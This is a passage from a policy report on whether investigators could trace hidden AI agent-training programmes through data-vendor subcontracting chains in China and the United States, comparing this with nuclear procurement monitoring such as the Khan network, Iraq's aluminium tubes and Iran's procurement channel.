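Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (November 2026) retells a case first reported by the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人 (Silicon Star). A leading AI developer in Beijing ordered 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming. It budgeted 50 yuan for each, or 5 million yuan in all (roughly $700,000).

| Who was paid | Price per item | Amount they kept |
|---|---|---|
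| Main contractor | 50 yuan | about 20 yuan |
| Regional outsourcing firm | 30 yuan | 15 to 18 yuan |
| Campus agents and organisers of part-time work | 12 to 15 yuan | 9 to 13.5 yuan |
| University students | 1.5 to 3 yuan | 1.5 to 3 yuan |

The students received 3 to 6% of what the developer paid. Z Finance doesn't name the developer or the contractors, so outsiders can't check the story. The order was for questions and answers, not agent tasks, but a developer could buy agent tasks through the same kind of chain.

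An investigator who started from a student would have to identify four payers in turn to reach the developer. If the investigator were 80% confident at each step and the steps were independent, confidence in the whole chain would be 0.8^4, or about 41%. In the earlier invented example, finding an order tailored to one unreleased model raised the probability of a hidden programme from 5% to 34%. If the investigator were only 41% sure that the order belonged to this developer, the probability would rise only to about 17%. An investigator who started from the main contractor would have only one payer to identify.

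Long chains of subcontractors also lower the quality of the data. Developers usually check only 3 to 5% of what they receive, so contractors have polished the first 5% and filled in the rest with scripts. The quality of agent tasks would probably fall even more, because reinforcement learning needs graders that a model can't cheat. A developer that wanted good tasks would therefore have a reason to keep the chain short, even if a longer one would hide it better.

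### Ordinary secrecy as cover

Developers mainly want to keep their plans from rivals, and most of this secrecy has nothing to do with breaking rules. Surge AI's *Data that Speaks for Itself, Independence that Speaks Volumes* says the company rarely talks publicly about its work "by design". Scale AI says it keeps each customer's data and operations separate. Dias (2026) reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that project nicknames, unnamed clients and confidentiality agreements are common across the industry.

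Codenames are therefore very weak evidence of a hidden programme. If every hidden programme used one and 95% of innocent projects did too, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.05. Finding a codename would then raise a 5% probability of a hidden programme to only 5.2%.

Developers may also use outside vendors partly to avoid legal responsibility, and one unnamed buyer's account suggests that some already do. Z Finance quotes this person, who is in charge of buying data for leading Chinese developers, as saying that much data work is close to the limits of copyright, privacy and other law, and that vendors act as a useful buffer.

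The closest documented case of data work that may have broken a rule concerns Russian surveillance. GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* recounts a 2024 investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found that workers in East Africa and South Asia had unknowingly labelled images for facial recognition systems that Russia used against protesters. Arends and Cleary identify the supplier of the training data as Toloka, which has since become part of the Dutch group Nebius.

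The reporters found the story through workers who were using YouTube, Reddit and Facebook to help each other with the tasks. In some of the videos, news headlines appeared on the workers' phones. The reporters used the headlines to show that the work had continued after governments imposed sanctions on the technology company behind it.

GIJN doesn't report that anyone kept these workers uninformed to evade sanctions. Appen's workers knew just as little about legal military projects. A developer that wanted to hide a banned programme might not need to ask its vendor for anything unusual, because workers already aren't told the client's name under ordinary terms.

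But those terms give a vendor no reason to hide the client from its own accountants or the tax office. An investigator should be much more suspicious if a vendor's books omit who ordered a project or list as the client a company with no apparent use for the material.

### When the buyer isn't the user

Even complete sales records may not show who trained on a dataset. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 硅星人 that the company designs some datasets with a single lab for its exclusive use and delivers others to several buyers. A worker who recognised a task from a shared dataset could confirm that it came from Mercor, but not which buyer had used it.

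Appen had the same kind of business long before AI agents. It built a catalogue of speech and text datasets and sold them to software companies. It also sold language data to military agencies, and reporters who saw those contracts still couldn't tell what the agencies had done with the data.

Buyers also alter the data they buy. According to 硅星人, a developer may buy 100,000 items and rewrite them in different forms to make 300,000. Inspectors who searched the developer's training data for a vendor's original text might then miss the rewritten items.

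Resale adds companies between the source of the data and the developer that uses it. Z Finance describes companies that can win orders but can't produce anything, others that have data but don't know how to sell it, and middlemen who take a cut for connecting them. Some young data companies have grown quickly by collecting the written-out reasoning of leading foreign models and selling it to Chinese developers. The foreign provider has a record of the account that used its model, but that account belongs to the reseller rather than the developer.

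Some people don't know that they are supplying training data. 凤凰网's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) reports that on 8 June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned about "relay" sites, which resell access to AI models. Some of these sites were keeping users' data and selling it to model makers for training. If a customer used a coding agent through such a site, the site could have sold a recording of that work (a trajectory). Data companies also buy the internal files of bankrupt firms to build simulated offices, and the sellers of those files have no reason to know which developer will use the offices.

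Large technology groups create a different difficulty because they buy data work for many purposes and also sell it to others. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer human labelling through their cloud services. A vendor that gets work this way may know more about the cloud provider than about the company that placed the order. Silva also mentions workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale. An order from one division reveals little about what another is training, though the group could move the material between divisions.

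### Records that could restore the link

Payments and finished work have to pass between the companies in a subcontracting chain, which leaves records even when nobody tells the workers who the end client is.

| Record | What it could connect | Who could obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Each company with the one that pays it | Banks, tax authorities, courts | Shows who paid, but not what the material was for |
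| Company filings | Brands with their owners, and listed vendors with their largest customers | Anyone, if they are public | Private vendors publish very little |
| Tax records | Companies with their income and suppliers | Tax authorities, sometimes courts | Authorities in several countries may have to cooperate |
| Platform accounts | Workers with projects and possibly clients | The vendor, regulators, and workers for their own data | The account holder may not have done the work |
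| File deliveries | The vendor with the account that received the files | The vendor, cloud providers, inspectors with legal powers | Shows only the first recipient |
| Lawsuits | Workers, vendors and sometimes clients | The parties, and the public if the court doesn't seal the papers | Slow, and the client may never come up |

Payments are easiest to trace to the client when there are no intermediaries. In November 2026, a lawyer posted on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that Tencent had sent 100 yuan for a small job, according to 脑极体, a Chinese technology publication. Tencent had recruited the lawyer directly, so the payment showed who the client was. In the 5 million yuan order, a student's payment would have shown a campus agent's name at most.

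Listed companies have to tell investors if they depend on a few customers. Such disclosures show that Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue before ending its contract in 2024. Mercor is private, but reporters who saw financing documents revealed the exact share of its revenue that comes from model makers. Neither kind of disclosure would show a $1 million order from a small developer.

Workers can sometimes trace part of the subcontracting chain without government help. In *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce*, Wangari and Vaidyanathan describe a project by the African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss non-profit Personaldata.io. The two groups used legal requests for workers' data to link workers in 39 African countries, through outsourcing firms mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, to clients including Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. Some intermediaries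 didn't fully comply with the requests.

The client may have records that match the vendor's. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to give clients workers' personal information to prove that it has checked the workers' identities. An investigator who found the same names at the vendor and the developer would have good evidence that the two were working together.

But the names on the accounts may be wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people trading verified accounts for Outlier and similar platforms, including in one chat group with about 1,000 members. Some of the sellers were swindlers, including one who took $100 from AlgorithmWatch and never delivered an account. Even so, an investigator who contacted a registered worker might reach someone who had never seen the task. The account would still show which project the work was for, so this trade hinders interviewing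 witnesses more than tracing companies.

Labour disputes have mostly confirmed clients that workers already knew. *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 Kenyan workers lost their jobs after Meta ended its contract with the outsourcing firm Sama. Silva reports that when data workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have argued that their vendors were responsible. This defence also confirms that the vendor worked for the developer. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that workers could sue Meta there despite the intermediary.

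The California wage cases against Scale and Surge are less likely to expose a hidden client. Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* reports that the complaint against Surge concerns how closely the company controls its contractors. The workers could therefore win without showing whose model they trained. They would have more reason to demand the client's name if they argued that the developer was also their employer.

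Appen's military work came to light through contracts, but the most recent one reporters saw was already at least five years old. When they filed freedom of information requests for more, one military unit sent 720 completely blacked-out pages. Private developers don't have to answer such requests.

Outsiders can still learn a lot about which companies deal with each other. Silva used public sources to identify at least 30 intermediaries working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, including 18 for Amazon alone. An investigator would normally need the main vendor's contract to connect a particular order with a particular developer, and would probably need a court order or a regulator's powers to get it. Twenty of the 30 intermediaries have their headquarters in the United States, so American authorities could demand their records even if the workers were in Kenya or the Philippines.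 The American authorities would need another government's help with most of the other ten.

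## How much can outsiders see of China's data-labelling industry?

Outsiders can learn a lot about the labelling that the Chinese government promotes, because officials publish plans, lists of cities and counts of workers. Most of the work they describe has little to do with AI agents. The companies that sell material for training agents are private, and outsiders know about their customers mainly from unnamed insiders cited in the Chinese trade press.

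### What the government builds and counts

In 2024, the National Data Administration, which runs China's data policy, chose seven cities as bases for data labelling: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. According to Z Finance, regional firms in Baoding, Datong and other places take on subcontracted work like the 5 million yuan order.

That December, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), issued the first national policy for the industry with the data administration and two ministries. NDRC's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025) sets a target of more than 20% growth a year through 2027. Companies can use vouchers from local governments to pay for data and computing, and officials are to encourage government bodies to buy labelling services. 环球网's *国家首次系统谋划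 这一新兴产业年均复合增长率将超20%* puts the industry at about 80 billion yuan in 2023. Growth of 20% a year would bring that to about 166 billion yuan by 2027.

The seven cities had about 140,000 labelling workers by mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). They had labelled more than 119 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), up from the 85 petabytes reported six months earlier in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个，规模超890PB* (高, 2025). The data administration has since announced 32 more labelling cities, for a total of 39 (高, 2026, *我国将在32个城市部署第二批数据标注先行先试工作*).

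The number of labelling companies is less clear. MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026) gives an official count of 482,000 companies in the whole data industry, of which labelling is a small part.

### How much of this is agent training?

The official figures don't separate agent training from other labelling, so any estimate of its share is a guess. Officials and state media mostly give examples of ordinary labelling. In Guizhou, a province with more than 10,000 labellers, 环球网 describes a man drawing boxes around cars, pedestrians and stone bollards in road scans for self-driving research. Qingdao's plan for 2026 to 2028 builds on the city's strengths in shipping, household appliances and railways, according to Haibao News' *Qingdao to Build “1+N” Data Annotation Industry System* (2026). The 32 new cities will cover manufacturing, healthcare, transport and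 robots.

Robots are harder to classify. Beijing's municipal government publishes lists of datasets in demand, and its March 2026 list includes recordings of people remotely operating humanoid robots, with the written instruction and the sequence of movements. These are trajectories, like a recording of someone using office software. A later list, 北京市经信局's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), adds first-person videos of hands manipulating objects. Whether training a robot on this material counts as agent training would depend on the rule, as it would for self-driving cars.

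Substantial training of office agents could be invisible in these totals. If a recording of one office task took up 10 megabytes, 10,000 recordings would fill 100 gigabytes, less than a millionth of the data the seven cities have labelled. A developer might need 54 people for twelve weeks to make 2,000 tasks, and they would be 0.04% of the cities' labelling workforce.

Spending gives a slightly better idea. Z Finance puts China's core budget for advanced training data at a little over 1 billion to 2 billion yuan (about $160 million to $300 million). If the labelling industry has grown by 20% a year since 2023, it is now worth about 138 billion yuan, and advanced data is around 1% of that. The share for agent training could be smaller, because advanced data also includes expert answers for chatbots, or larger, because labs make a lot of material themselves.

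The share is probably rising. At a meeting in Xiamen in November 2026, officials said labelling was moving towards work that needs experts, and from simple labels to labelling a whole process, according to the People's Daily's *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设* (2026). Labelling a whole process could include recordings of how an accountant closes the books, but it could equally mean written-out reasoning.

### The private market

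UniPat, the best-known of the new Chinese vendors, started in late 2025. In September 2026, it was in talks to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Alibaba would lead the investment, and Tencent and Sequoia China would join. The terms could still change, according to 信報財經新聞's *阿里據報領投前員工創辦AI評測實驗室*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

UniPat, whose founder Li Kuan previously worked on post-training at Alibaba, makes both tests and training data. An investigator who found UniPat among a developer's suppliers would therefore still have to work out whether the developer was training an agent or testing one. One of UniPat's tests, SaaS-Bench, gives a model 106 tasks in 23 business programs, according to 硅星人. American labs have begun to cite UniPat's tests in their model reports, according to 虎嗅's *前员工开的AI评测公司，阿里领投25亿美元估值* (2026).

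Other vendors are even less well known outside the industry. Humanlaya, like some other vendors, builds simulated offices from the files of bankrupt firms, and it looks for those that had about 100 staff at their peak. Copula Lab, whose founders came from the AI developer MiniMax, is preparing long tasks in Chinese finance. Many of their competitors sell only fixed recordings, in which a person has already chosen every step. A developer can use these recordings for supervised fine-tuning, but not as reinforcement learning environments, because they can't respond when the model tries a different step.

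People in the industry told 硅星人 that a trajectory of a user's behaviour can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete recording of a piece of work for around 10,000 yuan. These prices are close to the $200 to $2,000 that American vendors usually charge for a task. At the top price, 2,000 recordings would cost 20 million yuan, or 1 to 2% of Z Finance's figure for the core budget. An order that size would be easy to miss, even for someone who knew the national total.

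Outsiders don't know the national total with any confidence. Forbes estimates that six Chinese labs spend $500 million (about 3.4 billion yuan) a year with American vendors, which is well above Z Finance's figure for the core budget. The two figures could be consistent if "core" covers only the most demanding material or leaves out foreign vendors; otherwise, at least one is badly wrong.

Vendors' revenue doesn't settle the matter, since Z Finance reports that some have counted betting turnover as income.

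Reports about individual buyers also conflict. One vendor told 硅星人 that DeepSeek has staff whose job is to buy data, that MiniMax has only recently set up a purchasing process, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have all bought more this year. The vendor also said that Moonshot rarely buys from outside, but Kourabi and Patel suspect that Moonshot bought environments from Surge. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot placed a single large order, or the vendor may not know what its competitors sell.

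Even a confirmed purchase may reveal little about what a large company needs. A purchasing manager told Z Finance that rich companies approved huge budgets for chips and data at the start of the year. With the best chips hard to get, the companies spent the data money anyway, reasoning that more data wouldn't make their models worse. If this is common, innocent companies will place more orders, and each order will be weaker evidence of a hidden programme.

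### What outsiders can read

Government policy is the easiest part to follow. Officials gave the public a week in April 2026 to comment on a draft national plan for industrial datasets and issued the final version in June. CSET, an American research centre, translated the draft as *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026).

Translations can mislead readers. CSET's English version of the 2024 labelling policy has a heading about growing "state-owned" entities, but the Chinese term, 经营主体, means businesses of any kind. A reader who relied on the translation could conclude that the Chinese government planned to own the vendors.

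Chinese government bodies publish tenders, so labelling for a hospital or a city's traffic cameras may leave a public record, but a private developer like DeepSeek doesn't have to advertise what it wants. Beijing's lists of datasets come closest to public orders from AI developers, but they describe the data, its use and the required quality without naming the buyer.

Company filings help a little more. Alibaba and Tencent are listed in Hong Kong, and Z.ai and MiniMax joined them in January 2026. Hong Kong requires listed companies to state what percentage of their purchases comes from their five largest suppliers, but they can leave out the suppliers' names. A 20 million yuan order from Alibaba would be far too small to show up in that figure. UniPat and Humanlaya are private and publish much less.

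Developers' technical reports are by far the most useful documents for learning about agent training. DeepSeek has published how many environments and tasks it used for V3.2, and Z.ai has done the same for its coding environments. Developers publish these details to impress researchers and customers, and would presumably stop if the training became illegal.

The trade press would probably keep reporting, and its reporters have sources inside both vendors and labs. But those sources are mostly anonymous, and some of the best stories omit the facts an investigator would need. For example, Z Finance mentions an AI company that once forced all its staff to record their screens and assigned employees to label data, but it gives neither the company's name nor a date. By contrast, Meta's recording of its own staff became public within a week.

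### What they can't

Foreigners have lost some access to Chinese business records. In 2023, Wind, a leading provider of Chinese financial data, stopped giving some overseas customers company registration data, and other commercial databases also restricted foreign users. The restrictions make it harder to find out who owns a vendor, but they matter less for tracing an order, because company registers don't list customers.

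Chinese law is a bigger obstacle. Under China's 2021 Data Security Law, a company may not give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. A vendor in Beijing that received an American subpoena for its contracts would break the law if it complied without that approval.

A vendor that sent its workers' names and accounts abroad could also break the rules on personal data. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) describes a recent fine of about $1.5 million against Ctrip, a travel company, for illegally exporting personal data, and presents it as a sign of stricter enforcement.

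Interviewing people is risky as well. A revised counter-espionage law took effect in July 2023 and extended the definition of spying to documents and data that relate to national security and interests. A few months earlier, police had raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. Officials later fined Mintz for conducting surveys for foreigners without approval.

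State security officers also raided Capvision, a consultancy that arranges paid conversations with industry insiders. An investigator who paid Chinese contractors to describe their tasks would be doing much the same thing as Capvision, and the contractors would face most of the risk.

The vendors' links to the state are harder to assess. 第一财经's *国家数据局：深入实施国有企业数据效能提升行动* (2026) reports that the government subsidises labelling, plans to organise a network of labelling experts, and has given the state-owned National Data Group an important role in developing data. This doesn't show that the state controls UniPat or Humanlaya, but a vendor that relies on official support would have good reason not to disclose a programme the government wanted to hide.

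The government may soon be able to see much more of the industry. In October 2026, the data administration said it would survey the labelling cities' customers and suppliers, find out which datasets they need, and encourage them to register labelled datasets in a national system. It also plans to track how people use the datasets that pass its quality checks, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家数据局召开数据标注先行先试工作座谈会* (2026).

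If developers' orders for agent tasks are recorded in that system, Chinese officials could check them against a list of declared training. Foreign inspectors could do so only if Beijing shared the records, and they could not easily tell whether it had removed some first.

### What Chinese monitors could see of American purchases

Chinese monitors looking at the United States would start with more public information. Within five weeks of Forbes's investigation of American vendors, 虎嗅 had retold the findings in Chinese, naming vendors and customers. 硅星人 has interviewed a vice-president of Mercor, and a Scale AI researcher described the American market in the Chinese-language podcast episode *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (硅谷101, 2026). The podcast's hosts still called the industry extremely opaque to outsiders.

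| What an investigator wants to know | Foreign investigator looking at China | Chinese investigator looking at the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns a private vendor | Company registers, if they can get access | News of investments, since states such as Delaware don't publish shareholders |
| Who its customers are | Trade press, mostly from unnamed sources | Press, leaks, lawsuits and interviews with executives |
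| What government agencies buy | Published tenders | Published contracts |
| What is in a private contract | Nothing without help from Beijing | Nothing without help from Washington or a leak |

Commercial contacts would add to this, since American vendors already pitch their products to Chinese labs. A lab shopping for ready-made office tasks can learn what is on sale and perhaps which kinds of task other developers want. The NDRC's policy also encourages Chinese companies to take labelling work from abroad. If they win orders from American vendors, some of the people who make American training data will be within reach of Chinese officials.

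Even with all of this, Chinese monitors would not see most orders. American reporters with much better access needed months to identify a handful of sales. If a developer made its own tasks, there would be little for either Beijing or Washington to find.

The difference in access matters most when investigators find nothing. In the earlier invented example, they found orders tailored to one unreleased model at 30% of hidden programmes and 3% of innocent developers. If investigators looking at China found such orders only a third as often in both groups, any order they did find would be just as suspicious. But finding none would lower a 5% probability of a hidden programme only to 4.6%, compared with 3.7% at the original rates.

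## Does the monitoring of nuclear procurement offer a working model?

Governments have tracked purchases for secret nuclear programmes for about fifty years, giving them far more experience with nuclear goods than anyone has with training data. Some of their methods would carry over, but their record is mixed. Their best-known success relied on spies inside the supply network and on a ship that officials could stop, whereas datasets don't travel by ship.

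### How governments watch nuclear purchases

Supplier countries agree on lists of goods to control, and each government requires its exporters to get a licence before selling them abroad. The main group for nuclear goods, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India tested a bomb in 1974 using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. Its first list covered the most sensitive goods. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how much Iraq had been buying, the group added a second list for dual-use goods, which also have ordinary uses. Daniel Salisbury's *How the Private Sector Can Do More to Prevent Illicit Trade* (Arms Control Association, 2013) describes a cycle in which a shock leads to tighter controls and buyers then find ways around them.

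No list can cover everything a weapons programme needs. Most large factories use industrial control systems, for example, and governments can't reasonably require a licence for every sale just because a few might go to a secret enrichment plant. Many countries therefore have a catch-all rule, under which an exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted good if it knows or suspects that the buyer wants it for a weapons programme, or if its government has warned it. According to Salisbury, every nuclear case in a UN panel's 2013 report on Iran involved at least some unlisted items. But a catch-all rule depends on what the seller knows, so a buyer with a believable civilian purpose may get the goods without any official seeing the order.

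Exporters applying for a licence often have to attach an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states what the goods are for. Some buyers lie, and others buy through front companies. An American indictment of Li Fang Wei, a Chinese supplier to Iran's missile programme, listed 13 company names and eight personal aliases. Governments can also do their own checks. Wasil and colleagues describe Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme that checks sales of defence goods before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

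Companies also receive suspicious enquiries, such as an email from an unknown firm asking for a specialised alloy. Project Alpha, a British initiative that Salisbury worked on, collected these enquiries and dealt with more than 300 firms and trade bodies in two years. He would start with the makers of choke-point goods, which few companies produce and a weapons programme would struggle to make itself. But many of those companies are small, and some fear prosecution if they admit contact with a suspicious buyer. Salisbury suggests that a neutral organisation could collect the reports and remove the companies' names.

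A single enquiry to a supplier rarely reveals much. An order for vacuum pumps in one country and an order for high-strength aluminium in another both look ordinary, but an analyst who sees that both have the same delivery address may suspect a centrifuge plant.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also asked suppliers to provide this kind of information voluntarily. A talk listed on Georgia Tech's *Matti Tarvainen* page describes the scheme as outreach to collect trade data relevant to safeguards, the agency's checks on how countries use nuclear material. It is unclear how many companies still take part or whether their reports ever led to an inspection. The scheme is a precedent for asking suppliers to help, but it is weak evidence that their help would expose a hidden programme.

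### The Khan network and the BBC China

A. Q. Khan, who directed Pakistan's nuclear programme, sold centrifuge technology to other countries through a network of companies and middlemen. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium that a reactor or bomb needs. Khan's dealings with Libya are unusually well documented because Libya later gave inspectors access to its sites, staff and payment records.

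The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) traces the Khan network's sales to Libya over almost twenty years. Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but Libya thought the work was beyond its abilities. Around 1990, Libya bought design information but received no complete machines. Deliveries began in 1997, with 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In September 2000, Libya received two centrifuges of a more advanced type, and it then ordered 10,000. The network bought and shipped parts from 13 countries, so most manufacturers probably saw only a small piece of the project.

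The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the Iraq war, found that by early 2000 intelligence had put Khan at the centre of an international network. A US presidential commission on intelligence similarly concluded in *Case Study*, its chapter on Libya, that by 2000 information had shown that the network's centrifuge shipments were bound for Libya.

Yet officials did not seize the BBC China, a cargo ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, until October 2003. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, and the commission considers the seizure a critical factor in the decision. The seizure came about six years after the first deliveries and about three years after the agencies learned where the shipments were going. In those three years Libya received documents on nuclear weapon design and a workshop for making precision parts. The agencies may have waited partly to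 learn more about the network.

The delay did little damage because Libya was slow to use what it bought. Inspectors found the newer centrifuge parts in unopened boxes, and the rotating parts had never arrived, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). The officials who seized the shipment missed one container, which reached Libya in March 2004, though Libya reported it.

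The commission mostly credits agents and analysts who had penetrated the network, not licence applications or tips from manufacturers, so the case is better evidence for spying on suppliers than for checking their paperwork. The case also doesn't show how often monitoring works. Albright, Brannan and Stricker point out in *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan* that no one knows how many nuclear procurement operations exist. Without that number, nobody can calculate the share that investigators find.

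Export controls did help indirectly. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that if the controls had failed altogether, Iran and Libya could have bought from established suppliers and might not have needed Khan. The controls pushed these buyers towards a network with many members, which intelligence agencies could infiltrate. A ban on agent training might not have the same effect, because a developer that stopped using data vendors could use free tasks or have a model write new ones, leaving no network to infiltrate.

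The commission also criticises analysts for treating Libya's purchases as proof of what it could build. In 1999 they estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon in 2015, but in 2001 they brought the date forward to 2007, which turned out to be unrealistic. The commission thinks one cause was that the agencies had collected so much information about purchases, which may have led analysts to overrate it.

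Someone counting orders for agent tasks could make the same mistake, since a developer also needs chips and engineers, but the mistake would probably be smaller. Libya had design information for about nine years before it successfully tested a single centrifuge in 2000, whereas a developer can start using a well-made environment soon after it arrives.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA obtained samples from a seized shipment and concluded that the tubes were most likely for centrifuges. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for 81-millimetre rockets, and the IAEA agreed. In October 2002 most American agencies nevertheless judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, largely because of the tubes.

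The United States invaded Iraq the following March. The Iraq Survey Group then found that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that the rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

Comparing the order with Iraq's existing rockets would have given analysts good reason to doubt the CIA's conclusion that the tubes were for centrifuges. Iraq had told the IAEA in 1996 that it used the same alloy in those rockets, and the new tubes had exactly the same dimensions as the old ones. But the US Army's rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already made up its mind.

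The CIA also thought the order demanded more precision than rockets needed. Iraqi engineers seem to have tightened the requirements partly to make the rockets more accurate and partly because they feared blame for failures. A buyer can therefore set needlessly strict specifications without having a secret use for the goods.

After the 1991 war, American agencies discovered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. In 2002 their analysts worried about being surprised again, which made this false alarm more likely.

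The error can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. Much of the debate was about whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge, but the strength of the evidence also depended on how often countries making only rockets would order them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of a nuclear programme was 50% before the order, and that 30% of countries with such a programme would order these tubes. If analysts believed that only 2% of countries making only rockets would do so, the ratio would be 15 and the probability would rise to 94%. If the true share was 60%, the ratio would be 0.5 and the order should have lowered the probability to 33%.

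Investigators examining purchases of agent tasks would need the same knowledge of innocent buyers. The British AI Security Institute's order for a simulated company network and an automated grader would look alarming to someone who knew how developers train agents to hack but not how testers check for that ability.

### Iran's procurement channel

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran could buy controlled nuclear and dual-use goods if the sale went through an official channel. The seller's government sent a proposal to the UN Security Council, a working group of the countries in the agreement reviewed it, and the Council decided whether to approve it. The seller's government also had to secure the right to check how Iran used the goods.

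A legal procurement channel can make other evidence stronger. If honest buyers can get what they need legally, fewer of them will buy in secret, so a secret purchase becomes more suspicious. The channel also gives inspectors a record of where the lawful goods should be.

Countries used the channel very little. By July 2017, about 18 months after it opened, they had submitted 18 proposals, according to a presentation by the United Nations (2017). The Council had approved 12, three were pending and the sellers' governments had withdrawn three. A decision took 46 days. Only three countries submitted the 10 proposals that the working group reviewed in roughly the first half of that year, according to a separate report from the United Nations (2017).

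The United States left the working group in May 2018 (United Nations, 2018), and the remaining members continued without it. From late June to December 2022, the Council approved no new proposals but received eight notifications of permitted nuclear work (United Nations, 2022).

In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom accused Iran of breaking the agreement and started the process of restoring the earlier UN sanctions. The sanctions returned on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran's Foreign Ministry says the European move had no legal effect.

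These figures don't show whether the channel exposed or deterred secret purchases. Iran may have needed few of the goods or bought them outside the channel, or companies may have feared American sanctions. The channel showed that rival governments could review individual sales together for a time, but it depended on a political agreement that the United States abandoned within three years.

Reviews this slow would be a problem for AI. Developers sign data contracts by the quarter, and a 46-day review would take up half a quarter. The channel handled about one proposal a month, while a single leading developer may have contracts with more than a dozen vendors. A national regulator could presumably decide faster than the Security Council, but it would have to review whole contracts or suppliers rather than individual tasks, since one developer might order 50,000 tasks a month.

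### Where training data differ from nuclear goods

| Feature | Nuclear goods | Agent tasks and environments |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Impossible for machines and uranium, easy for digital designs | Easy and almost free |
| Makers | Few for the most specialised parts | About 40 known vendors, plus developers and AI models |
| Border checks | Customs officers can inspect and hold shipments | None, because buyers can download the files |
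| What the specification reveals | Sometimes the purpose, if experts compare it with ordinary uses | Often that the buyer is training a model, rarely that it is breaking a rule |
| Time from purchase to result | Often years | Weeks or months |
| Suppliers' reasons to report | Legal penalties and reputation, against lost sales and fear of prosecution | Few today, because sales are legal and clients expect secrecy |

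The most serious difference is that data can be copied. By seizing the BBC China, officials stopped most of its cargo from reaching Libya. If they intercepted a dataset, they could never be sure that they had every copy. The IAEA has had this problem with nuclear designs. In 2004 Libya told the agency that it had received no weapon designs in electronic form, and the agency considered it "practically impossible" to prove or disprove this. The agency later found that much of the network's sensitive information existed electronically, which made it easier to spread. Nearly everything a buyer needs from a vendor for agent training is electronic.

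Agent training also produces results sooner than a nuclear program does, so monitors have much less room for delay. Investigators followed Khan's shipments for about three years and still stopped Libya from getting a working enrichment plant. A developer could train several generations of agents in that time.

A list of controlled environments would be difficult to write. A list that covered every simulated spreadsheet or code repository would catch a large share of ordinary AI work, while a vendor could easily avoid a list of particular programs by building something slightly different. A catch-all rule would suit the market better, but it would do little to control ready-made datasets because their sellers may know nothing about the buyer's plans.

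End-user certificates would at least make a dishonest buyer put a false statement in writing, but they would have a similar limitation. After a machine tool is sold, an inspector can visit the factory and see whether it is making car parts. But if a developer bought tasks for testing, an inspector could see it using them for testing and still miss a second copy used for training.

Combining reports from many suppliers is the nuclear monitoring practice that would transfer best. A developer that splits an order among twelve vendors may look like a small customer to each of them, but an analyst with all twelve reports would see the total. Vendors could report requests, such as Tencent's wish list at the Seoul conference, as well as sales.

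Getting suppliers to cooperate may be harder for AI than for nuclear procurement. Salisbury hopes that large defence and aerospace companies will make the suppliers that depend on their business check customers more carefully. A few AI developers have similar influence over data vendors, but they are also the buyers a regulator would want to watch.

### Is the comparison with nuclear technology misleading?

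Some specialists think AI policy should avoid the nuclear model altogether. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the model to work well.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn describe nuclear controls as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and they see no equivalent for AI. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced ones to China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. AI also has many more ordinary uses than nuclear technology, and its value to a country rises gradually as it improves, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position. Horowitz and Kahn would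 rather model AI governance on bodies that set shared standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

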